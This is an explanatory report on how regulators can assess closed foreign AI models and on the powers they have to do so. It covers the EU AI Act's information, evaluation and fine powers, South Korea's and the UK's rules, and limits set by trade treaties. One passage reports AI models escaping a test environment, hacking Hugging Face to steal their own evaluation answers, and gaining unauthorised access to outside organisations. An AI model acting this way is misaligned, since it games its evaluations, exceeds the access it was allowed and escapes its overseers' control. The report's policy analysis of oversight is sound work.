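# How governments can assess foreign proprietary AI models whose training data and parameters are undisclosed

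## What is hidden in a closed foreign model, and what a regulator has to establish

A closed AI model is one that outsiders can use only through its developer's service. The developer, or provider, keeps the model on computers it controls, receives questions over the internet and sends back answers. The US companies Anthropic and OpenAI offer Claude and the GPT models this way. Few countries have a company that makes models this capable. When hospitals, banks or ministries elsewhere want to use one, their governments have to judge a foreign product without seeing most of its parts.

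In the European Union, much of this work falls to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models. Under the EU's AI Act, these are models that can do a wide range of tasks and that other firms can build into many products. Elsewhere, the work may fall to a data protection authority, a cybersecurity agency or the officials who buy software. Any assessor has to start with what lies between the training data and the model's answer.

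### From training data to answer

The training data for a large language model consists of web pages, books and code, some of it licensed, some written to order and some generated by other models. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model predicts this data well. The provider then trains this base model further on sample conversations and graded answers so that it follows instructions and refuses certain requests. This later training can change a model substantially. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, yet presented it as closer to the best US systems.

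*FALC* (2026), a framework for forensic investigators, points out that people who use ChatGPT or Claude are dealing with a larger system, not directly with the model. The provider's software checks the incoming message and may add documents it has looked up. It usually also puts standing instructions on role, tone and limits (a "system prompt") in front of the user's words. Filters, some of them trained models themselves, screen the question or the answer. Firms that build products on the model reach this whole system through an API, the interface their software uses to send requests and receive replies.

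A little notation helps here. If *x* is the user's message and *y* the answer, then roughly

*y* = *F*( *M*<sub>θ</sub>( *s*, *P*(*x*) ) )

where *P* checks and prepares the message, *s* stands for the system instructions, *M*<sub>θ</sub> is the model with weights θ, and *F* is the output filter. An outside tester picks *x* and reads *y*. Suppose the tester asks for help in breaking into a power company's network and gets a refusal. The cause may lie in θ, *s*, *P* or *F*, and the refusal alone rarely reveals which. That matters because a provider can rewrite *s* or switch off *F* quickly, for one customer or for all, whereas changing θ takes another round of training. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) gives the example of a content-moderation API, which an outside auditor may take for a single component. People inside the company see a model, filters, review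 queues and customisation layers.

| Part | Provider | Paying customer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Everything it collected | A published summary at most | The summary, plus any documents it can legally demand |
| Weights | Full copy | Nothing | Nothing, unless the provider grants access |
| Later training | Data, methods and grading rules | Only the effects on answers | The effects, plus documents on demand |
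| System instructions | Full text | Its own, and the provider's if published | The same, plus the provider's on demand |
| Filters | Design, settings and logs | A blocked or altered answer | The same, or by agreement a version with weaker filters |
| API | Traffic from all customers | Its own requests and answers | The same as a customer, once it has an account |

Customers have had little information about closed models for years. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) found that researchers could sample answers from many closed models and even fine-tune some of them, but often could not reach base models or filters, and that most providers gave poor information about versions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure about their flagship models of mid-2025.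 The average score was about 41 out of 100. On the properties of the training data, such as its size, languages and subject matter, the average was 15%, and eight companies scored nothing. Six of the eight companies with closed flagships, including OpenAI and Google, also scored nothing on basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture.

### Why providers keep the rest to themselves

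Companies withhold this information partly for commercial and legal reasons. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies don't disclose their spending on computing power because they see it as a competitive advantage. Copyright suits discourage providers from listing their data sources (Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion), and a published account of a model's risks may help future plaintiffs.

Disclosing the weights raises worries about theft and misuse. Anyone who copies them gets the model without paying to train it and can run it outside the provider's control. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well these resist clever prompts. Even a company that publishes weights may delay their release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly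 as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

Some of these reasons apply less strongly to a regulator than others. The risk of theft and misuse is a good argument against publishing weights but a weaker one against showing them to a few officials in a guarded room, although a badly protected government copy could also be stolen. Legal exposure is a stronger reason to withhold documents from a regulator, because a promise of confidentiality is little comfort when the authority reading them may also impose the fine. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, observes that companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access precisely because it is a regulator.

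Companies can choose to disclose what goes into their models, as IBM did when it earned every available point for disclosure about data, computing power and other inputs. But IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, so its example is weaker evidence that OpenAI or Google could do the same at a similar cost to their business.

### Closed, foreign and unreadable

Secrecy is one reason these models are hard to assess. Two other difficulties tend to come with it, and they need different remedies.

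The regulator of a closed model lacks its weights, data and settings, though a law or contract could in principle require the provider to disclose them. If the provider is also abroad, the regulator has less power over it. A domestic company may be just as secretive, but a regulator can summon its staff or enter its offices without another government intervening. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. According to RUSI, the company complied by cutting off every customer. Techzine reported that the US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, still did not get access until three months after Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

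The remaining difficulty would persist even if the provider were domestic and disclosed everything. Weights are numbers, and nobody can yet tell from them what a model will do in every situation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that generative AI is opaque "in a way that fundamentally differs from traditional software". He was hopeful about research into the inner workings of models but thought the models were advancing faster. An inspector can search ordinary software for the line of code that produces a given result, but mostly has to run a language model and observe what it does. Having the weights allows better tests, but a regulator would still need to test the model.

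Foreign models with downloadable weights make it possible to separate these difficulties. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) evaluated one of them, China's DeepSeek V4 Pro, on cloud processors it ran itself. It used the developer's recommended settings and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a mistake in its own set-up. It then ran a wider set of tests, some of them not public. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about level with US models that were two months old, but on CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. A regulator can run the same questions on a closed model, but only on the provider's machines, with system instructions and filters that the regulator may know nothing about.

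Downloadable weights reveal little about the training data, however. Wan and colleagues gave DeepSeek 17% for disclosing how it acquired its data and 20% for disclosing the data's properties, compared with 25% and zero for Anthropic. Downloadable weights also weaken the regulator's control over distribution. According to CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, the rules reach foreign providers, but a downloadable file can still cross the border.

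### Five claims inside "safe and lawful"

No single test can show whether a model is safe and lawful, because the question involves at least five claims, and a model can satisfy one while failing another.

The first thing a regulator has to establish is capability, meaning what the model can do when testers try hard to get the most out of it, an effort they call elicitation. A success shows that the model can do a task, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because a filter, poor instructions or too little computing time may have caused it. Testers usually measure a system with a particular access method and settings, as *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes clear, so the score may not hold for another configuration.

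A regulator must separately establish how the model behaves in ordinary use and under attack, and how well its safeguards hold. A single score cannot cover all of this. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of US models, but the model seemed harder to hijack or to talk out of its restrictions than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had examined. Some harms appear only over months of use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) lists addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm, and a regulator needs usage records as well as tests to assess these.

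Many copyright and privacy questions depend on the training data. A model may pass every safety test and still have been trained on data that the provider had no right to use. The data also affect how reliable a capability score is, because a model trained on the test questions may be repeating memorized answers. None of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

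The security claim is that the provider stores and runs the model in a way that prevents outsiders from stealing the weights, reading users' messages or tampering with the service. A regulator can learn very little about this from the model's answers. The evidence comes from the company's records, buildings and staff.

Finally, a regulator has to establish that the model in service is the one it assessed. When ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026, neither the Commission nor Anthropic said which configuration it had, according to TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic had by then released a restricted Mythos 5.1 with different safeguards, which Techzine reported ENISA did not have. Researchers face the same problem. For *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, a study of AI systems as graders of counselling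 transcripts, the research team could reach Fable 5 only through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, because its API account did not offer the model. The team disabled the tool's coding instructions and verified the model's identity for each rating, but acknowledges that the model still cannot be separated from the route used to reach it.

| Claim | Evidence a regulator can gather from outside | Evidence that depends on the provider |
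|---|---|---|
| Capability: what the model can do | Tests through the API, preferably with unpublished questions; results from other governments' institutes | Tests on a version with weaker safeguards; the provider's own results, including poor ones |
| Behaviour: how it acts and how well safeguards hold | Attempts to defeat the safeguards; complaints and incident reports | System instructions, filter designs, usage and misuse records |
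| Training data: what went into the model | Published summaries; court filings; traces of particular works in the answers | Inventories of datasets, licences, collection logs, samples of the data |
| Security: how the provider holds and runs it | Public reports of breaches; checks on exposed services | Security audits, access logs, site visits, staff interviews |
| Identity: whether the assessed model is the one in service | Repeated comparison of answers over time; version labels and change logs | Deployment records; attestation, meaning technical proof of which model ran |

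### Model, product and certificate

A regulator also has to specify exactly what it is assessing. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 official and technical documents and found the boundary between models and systems poorly defined. They propose defining a model as trained parameters and their architecture, and a system as one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects them with any other components. Under these definitions, a small set of extra trained weights attached to a finished model is part of the model, but system instructions and a database that the model consults are not. Filters are harder to classify, because some contain trained parameters and some are plain rules.

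Assessing a model means studying what many products have in common. Assessing a product, such as a hospital's chatbot, also requires examining what the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, has built around it. Court and regulatory cases show why a finding about one may not settle the other. A Chinese court convicted the developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material, and placed the fault with them rather than the underlying model because their own system-level components had led the model to produce it. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data behind GPT-3.5, and the service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that this remedy applied to the product, while the data may already have been embedded in the model.

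An assessment of either kind is a finding reached by a stated method on a stated date. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are assessments because they give scores and comparisons but don't approve or forbid anything. A certificate is a regulator's formal statement that a model or system meets stated requirements, within a stated scope and period. Buyers may rely on a certificate without reading the tests behind it, so it has to specify the version and configuration tested, the requirements applied, and the changes that would end its validity. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the provider adjusts the model or the software around it, and they want findings to lapse automatically once the main assumptions behind them fail. They are discussing independent auditors, but a state certificate needs such conditions at least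 as much. A regulator can also certify a particular use, such as producing summaries of case files that a clerk then checks, without certifying the model as a whole.

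## Legal powers over a provider based abroad

A state can impose duties on a foreign company because it controls who may sell on its territory. Under laws on foreign products, a company that offers its model to customers in the country takes on these duties, wherever its computers are. Without them, a company in San Francisco would have no obvious reason to answer a letter from Brussels or Seoul. The law may also make the company name a local representative, set fines as a share of its worldwide turnover, and let the regulator take the product off the market.

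The EU has for years required some foreign companies to appoint a representative in the EU. Friedl (2025) finds this requirement in its rules on personal data, online platforms, cybersecurity and medical devices. The AI Act extends it to foreign providers of general-purpose AI models.

### Entering the EU market

The Act's rules on these models bind any provider that places one on the Union market, wherever the provider is established. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes placing as making a model available in the Union for the first time, whether through an API, a download, a cloud service or an application. A US company with no European office can do this just by opening its API to customers in France. The FAQ also counts some internal uses, such as running the model in a process that is essential to a service for others. The FAQ relies on non-binding Commission guidelines,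 since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Once the model is on the market, the provider has to keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones, must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so for now a regulator may have fewer obligations to enforce for an older model than for its successor.

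Before entering the market, a provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm inside the EU that answers to the regulator on the provider's behalf. Article 54 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a written mandate, under which the representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other obligations, and keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years. The representative must hand over documents when the AI Office gives reasons for its request, and cooperate in any action the Office takes over the model, including after another firm has built the model into a product. The AI Office may write to the representative instead of the provider, which makes it harder for the provider to claim that it never received a request.

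If the representative has reason to believe that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. This would be a valuable warning, but the representative may be slow to give it because it depends on the provider for its fee and for most of what it knows. The fines for general-purpose models apply only to the provider. A representative such as a law firm in Dublin also cannot give the regulator access to a model that runs in Virginia. The regulator can get a contact address and documentation from the representative, but it has to press the provider for anything more.

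### From first questions to a fine

In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers, which it has held since 2 August 2026, for cases where dialogue isn't enough. The AI Act also provides for a "structured dialogue" before a formal request for information, access or corrective measures, but the AI Office may skip it. A provider that declines to take part commits no separate offence but can expect a formal request.

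That request comes under Article 91. The European Commission's *Article 91* page says the Commission may demand the documentation that the Act obliges the provider to keep, and any further information it needs to judge whether the provider complies. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to send a request if the panel needs the information for its own work. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the provider must supply and by when, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply for the provider, but the provider remains responsible for what they send. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026.

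Documents may not be enough, and Article 92 then allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It also needs one of two grounds, which the European Commission's *Article 92* page sets out:

- The information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to assess whether the provider complies.
- It wants to investigate systemic risks at Union level, in particular after a formal alert from the scientific panel.

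The AI Office can test an advanced model that seems dangerous without first requesting documents, because an investigation of systemic risks does not require that step. For a less advanced model, it has to request documents first. In either case, the Commission may ask for access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", ask a provider to meet its basic obligations, take measures to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. It can request risk-reducing measures only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at Union level. The article does not set this condition for withdrawal, which is odd because withdrawal is the harsher remedy. A court would probably read "necessary and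 appropriate" strictly if the Commission tried to remove a model that nobody had tested. The provider of a systemic-risk model can also end the matter by offering commitments, which the Commission may then make binding.

A closed model is easier to withdraw than most products because the provider can refuse requests from EU accounts and customers hold no copies. Withdrawal also quickly cuts off those customers, including any hospital or ministry that has come to rely on the model.

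Fines come under Article 101. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the ceiling as 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. With *T* for turnover, the maximum is

max(0.03 × *T*, €15 million)

and the percentage becomes the larger figure once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, even if it had earned very little of that money in Europe. The Commission has to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently in one of four ways. It broke the Act's rules, failed to answer an information request properly, ignored a measure under Article 93, or withheld access for an evaluation. The Commission can therefore fine a company for refusing access without proving that anything is wrong with the model. That matters a great deal when the evidence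 of a fault is in the part the company won't show.

Fining a provider takes time because the Commission must first send its preliminary findings and hear the provider, and the Court of Justice may then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Closed models may have successors within months, so the Commission's decision could arrive after the model has left the market. It is also unclear whether the Commission can impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to comply. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in its rules for setting amounts, but its opening paragraph only creates a power to impose fines.

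### What the Commission may demand in an evaluation

Article 92 gives little detail about what access means in practice, so a provider might have complied by handing over an ordinary API key. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, makes that much harder. When the Commission asks for access, its decision must name the technical means, tools, components and conditions, and set a deadline. It may also set minimum standards for speed and request volume. Otherwise, a provider could make a large set of tests impractical by serving the evaluators slowly.

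The regulation then lists the kinds of access that the Commission may demand:

- access through an API
- internal access
- the source code
- the model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while someone is interacting with it

Access may extend to everything the provider's own employees can reach, and the list isn't exhaustive, so the Commission can legally obtain much more access than a paying customer has. But access has to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, and the Commission would struggle to justify demanding the weights to check a fault that is plain in the model's answers. The text also refers to "access to model weights" and doesn't mention delivery of a copy. A provider can therefore argue for inspection on its own premises, provided that the evaluators can do their work there.

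That proviso comes from another rule, which forbids technical or other constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". A provider might slow an ordinary account after a few thousand requests or close it after repeated questions about nerve agents, and either restriction could ruin a safety test. The word "materially" leaves room for dispute, because a provider may call a filter a necessary security measure while the evaluator considers it an obstacle.

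The Commission may also require the provider to disable logging that could track the Commission's use of the model. If the company could read the test questions, it could fix only the weaknesses they exposed and leave similar ones, or train its next model on the questions. But logs also help a company detect theft, and its security staff would especially want to monitor an evaluator with access to the weights. The regulation lets the Commission have logging disabled only as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Presumably the two sides could agree to log who entered the system and what they copied, but not the content of the tests, though the regulation doesn't specify this.

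The Commission may have outside experts do some of the testing. It can choose them through a public call, from a standing list drawn up after such a call, by ordinary public procurement, or directly from the scientific panel. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, has evaluated models for the Commission before, or has had contracts with the provider being assessed or any other provider during at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, stay independent throughout the appointment, and properly secure business secrets. The provider may object if it gives reasons, and the Commission may dismiss an expert who loses independence or fails to protect confidential information.

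The rule on contracts is sensible but hard to apply. The regulation tells the Commission to take an expert's contracts with AI companies into account but doesn't make them an automatic bar. Many of the people who know how to test advanced models learned by working with the companies that make them, so a strict reading would exclude much of the available expertise. A loose reading would invite complaints from providers that a competitor's contractor had been given access to their models.

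In urgent cases, the regulation lets the Commission, before opening formal proceedings, order a provider to take interim measures. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must find on first examination that the provider has broken the Act. The measures can include keeping a model off the market. This is the fastest power in the system and probably the easiest to challenge in court, because interim measures don't appear in Articles 91 to 93 and 101. A provider could argue that a regulation on procedure can't create a power that isn't in the Act.

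Providers also gained some protection. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) reported that the March draft gave them at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings. The final text gives them at least 21 days and 50 pages for their answer. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the conduct continued over time, this period starts when the conduct ends. Each information request, request for access or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the period, but the total cannot exceed ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

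### Models that are still in testing

All these powers assume that the provider has put a model on the market. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 raised the question of what happens before a model reaches the market. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that two OpenAI models had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to their own evaluation. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

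Lawyers questioned its right to do so. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the story, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) repeats the arguments from it. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one put into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

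The wording of the Act supports Scannell on the narrow point. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", and the definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for research before release. The official's test is based on effects, but the Act's depends on whether somebody has supplied the model to the market in the course of business. An agent that breaks into a company's servers hasn't been supplied to that company in any ordinary sense. The comparison with a virus is a good argument for changing the law, but a weaker reading of the current one.

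The Commission has a better argument in some cases where a company uses a model in-house before releasing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) starts from the fact that the Act covers AI systems that a provider puts into service for its own use in the EU. To get work out of a new model, a company usually builds it into a system, such as a coding assistant with access to files and tools. On the paper's reading, one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at its start, then treats the model inside that system as placed on the market. A model that no customer has ever seen could therefore fall under the Act once the provider's engineers in Paris start using it.

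Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than stretching "placing on the market", but still calls the question open. The same recital excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The argument also depends on a connection with the EU, such as staff who use the system there or receive its output. It is weak for a model still being tested, because an agent in a test environment is not yet in service.

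Some duties begin before release. A provider must appoint its representative before placing the model on the market, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes that, once a model qualifies as general-purpose, the Commission counts the obligations from the start of its main training run. But a duty to announce a model gives the Commission less power than a right to inspect the laboratory that is testing it.

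In practice, the Commission may not need to win this argument. Once a model is on the market, the exclusion for earlier testing no longer removes it from the Act, and the provider must document how it trained and tested the model. Both companies also had other models on sale in Europe, and the Commission can ask whether the security around those is adequate. The Next Web named OpenAI's flagship, Sol, as one of the models that escaped. If Sol was already on sale in the EU at the time, the exclusion's wording wouldn't cover it, even though the incident happened during a test. The case is harder if a foreign company keeps a model on its own computers and never offers it to Europeans, because the Commission may have to wait for an incident and argue about its powers afterwards.

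As of late November 2026, the Commission was still asking questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament call on the Commission to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines.

### South Korea and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users (정 and 이, 2026, *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, "What does a domestic representative do?"). A foreign company can come under the law even if it has no server or office in Korea. But it must appoint a domestic representative only if it meets one of four conditions, so the duty is narrower than the EU's.

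| | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a representative | Every non-EU provider of a general-purpose AI model, apart from some open-source ones | Foreign AI businesses with total revenue of at least KRW 1 trillion (about $662 million), AI-service revenue of at least KRW 10 billion (about $6.6 million), a million average daily Korean users, or an earlier fine for defying a government order |
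| What the representative does | Keeps the documentation and answers the regulator on all compliance matters | Submits safety results, asks whether a system counts as "high-impact", and supports safety measures for such systems |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | KRW 30 million (about $21,000) |
| Power to stop the service | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Suspension if the service threatens safety |

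Under the Korean law, if the representative breaks the law while carrying out its tasks, the violation counts as the foreign company's own. But the fines are small for a large AI company. Failing to appoint a representative carries a flat fine of KRW 20 million (about $14,000), whether it is the first violation or the third. Defying a corrective order also falls under the KRW 30 million cap, according to Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act*.

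Early compliance was poor. In August 2026, Anthropic was the only company to have registered a representative (이, 2026, *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동*, ZDNet Korea). The science ministry was urging the others to follow, almost a year after it had said that OpenAI and Google would have to appoint one. The ministry already had working contacts with the companies. The low fine may not be the main reason for the poor compliance, since The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported that the ministry would defer fines for at least a year. The fine's effect will be tested only when the ministry starts to collect it.

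Other Korean laws may be more useful. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that meaningful oversight will come from outside the AI law. In November 2026, Korea's competition authority published guidelines under a consumer protection law that require large foreign platforms, including OpenAI, to appoint representatives by 21 January. *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* (Lee, 2026) reports that companies may face immediate investigation if they don't comply. The representatives handle consumer disputes and regulatory inquiries, which is useful after a complaint but doesn't give regulators access to test a model.

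The UK has no comparable statute. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* is part of a legal guide that compares the EU Act with the UK's AI "principles". The principles guide existing regulators, but they don't require a foreign developer to appoint a representative or to let the government inspect its weights. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models by agreement with the companies.

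Older UK laws reach foreign companies in particular fields. The Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, lets the communications regulator Ofcom demand information from overseas services with links to the UK. Ofcom can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to have their payments or internet access cut off. The percentage is higher than the AI Act's. However, Parliament wrote the law for search engines and services where users share content, and it doesn't give Ofcom a general power to evaluate language models. Data protection law also applies to foreign companies that handle the data of people in the UK, but it too covers only part of the problem.

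Given the wariness of regulators that RUSI described, a British tester that can't fine anyone may get more access, and get it sooner, through a voluntary arrangement. But if a company refuses or offers less than the tester needs, the EU can fine it, while a UK official can complain or advise public bodies not to buy.

### Why a small market may be unable to use the same powers

If a country of three million people outside the EU copied the AI Act word for word, it would have the formal power to demand the weights of a US model and fine the provider 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the provider could respond by blocking the country's users.

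Whether a provider grants access or refuses depends largely on how much it earns in that market compared with the cost of complying. Much of the cost is fixed, because secure rooms, legal advice and engineers' time cost about the same whether the inspectors represent three million people or 450 million. If access for one government cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), a market that brought in $2 billion in profit would cover it a hundred times over, but one that brought in $5 million would not cover it. The provider also has to consider that if it shows its weights to one small state, dozens of others may ask, and each inspection adds some risk of theft. It may therefore refuse a country that would be profitable on its own.

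The fine has a similar weakness. If the company has no money, staff or property in the country, the regulator can't easily collect, and foreign courts generally won't enforce another state's penalties. The most the regulator can then expect to collect is roughly what the company would pay to keep selling there. A law can set the fine at 3% of worldwide turnover, but in a small market that may be many times what the company's business there is worth, and the company would sooner leave than pay.

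Withdrawal can also hurt the state more than the provider, because local hospitals and firms lose a tool they have built into their work and may have no domestic substitute. Even South Korea, a much larger market with its own AI companies, worries about dependence. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports a warning from the vice chairman of the country's national AI council that US export controls on the best models could return at any time. A government that depends on foreign models will think carefully before threatening to cut off its own access.

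Legal access to a model's weights is of little use without staff who can run and examine the model, and even the EU has few. The Next Web reported that the AI Office unit that evaluates advanced models employed 36 people when the Office's enforcement powers began. It also reported that the Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament warned that the Office's resources didn't match its tasks. A small regulator might have two or three suitable people, if it can keep them from leaving for the companies they inspect.

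Small countries have much more power over a foreign provider if they belong to the EU. Estonia's authorities, for example, can ask the AI Office to request information from OpenAI for them, and OpenAI would risk its sales across the whole Union by refusing. A small country outside any such bloc has more power over its own institutions than over the provider. It can forbid its hospitals and ministries to use a model until the provider has answered certain questions, and it can enforce that order, but the provider may still choose to give up the sale rather than answer.

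## How trade treaties and home governments limit access

A trade agreement may prevent a regulator from demanding a foreign model's source code, even if domestic law allows the demand. Several agreements bar governments from requiring source code, the text programmers write to tell a computer what to do, as a condition of letting a product onto the market. The provider's home government can also limit access without a treaty. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until US officials had examined them.

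The EU has not joined any of the agreements compared here, so the Commission's access powers under the AI Act don't have to comply with them. Canada and Mexico have less freedom to demand access, and Malaysia and Indonesia may soon have less too.

### The wording of the clauses

Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, bars each country from requiring access to the source code of another member's software "as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use" of that software (Global Affairs Canada, *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*). The ban also covers an algorithm "expressed in that source code". A second paragraph lets a regulator or court require a company to preserve its code and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, subject to safeguards against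 unauthorised disclosure.

The CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries that the UK has since joined, has an older and narrower source-code clause. It comes from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which the US signed and then abandoned. IP-Watch's *TPP Article 14.17 Free Software No Harm No Foul* (2015) printed the original, and Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* has the same wording from the later agreement. The clause applies only to mass-market software, excludes software for critical infrastructure and doesn't mention algorithms. It also has no exception for a regulator's investigation. Public Citizen, a US consumer group, noted in its analysis of the original chapter that the chapter didn't cover government procurement and that countries could list measures exempt from the source-code rule. Because the US never joined the CPTPP,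 the clause doesn't protect a model that OpenAI owns in California, although it might protect one that a Japanese company owns.

The newest clauses are broader and appear in the "agreements on reciprocal trade" that the US has been signing since 2025. In these agreements, the US sets a tariff rate for a country's goods and the country accepts a long list of commitments. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), a comparison by the US technology industry association CCIA, counts ten of them, including the *Malaysia - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, signed in October 2025, and the *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Republic of Indonesia*. Under Article 3.4 of each of these two, the partner may not make US companies provide access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition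 of doing business. The US makes no matching promise in that article about Malaysian or Indonesian software.

| | USMCA | CPTPP | Malaysia–US | Indonesia–US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners who benefit | Companies of the other members | Companies of the other members | US companies | US companies |
| What the ban covers | Source code and algorithms expressed in it | Source code of mass-market software | Technology, production processes, source code, other proprietary knowledge | The same as Malaysia |
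| Exception for a specific investigation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Other exceptions | Government procurement | Procurement, critical infrastructure, commercial contracts, code changes needed to obey the law | Procurement, critical infrastructure, commercial contracts, code changes needed to obey the law, financial prudence | Procurement |
| Response to a breach | Dispute panel | Dispute panel | Action under the other side's own law, including tariffs | The same as Malaysia |

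The procurement exception matters a great deal to a small country, because it may have more power as a buyer than as a regulator. In the texts that CCIA reproduces, the clauses for Argentina, Bangladesh, Ecuador, Indonesia and Malaysia contain the exception, but those for Cambodia, El Salvador, Guatemala, Jordan and Taiwan don't. A Jordanian ministry that refused to buy a US model without seeing its code would therefore have a weaker case than a Malaysian one. The Jordanian ministry could still argue that losing one contract doesn't prevent a company from doing business in Jordan.

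### Which clauses are in force

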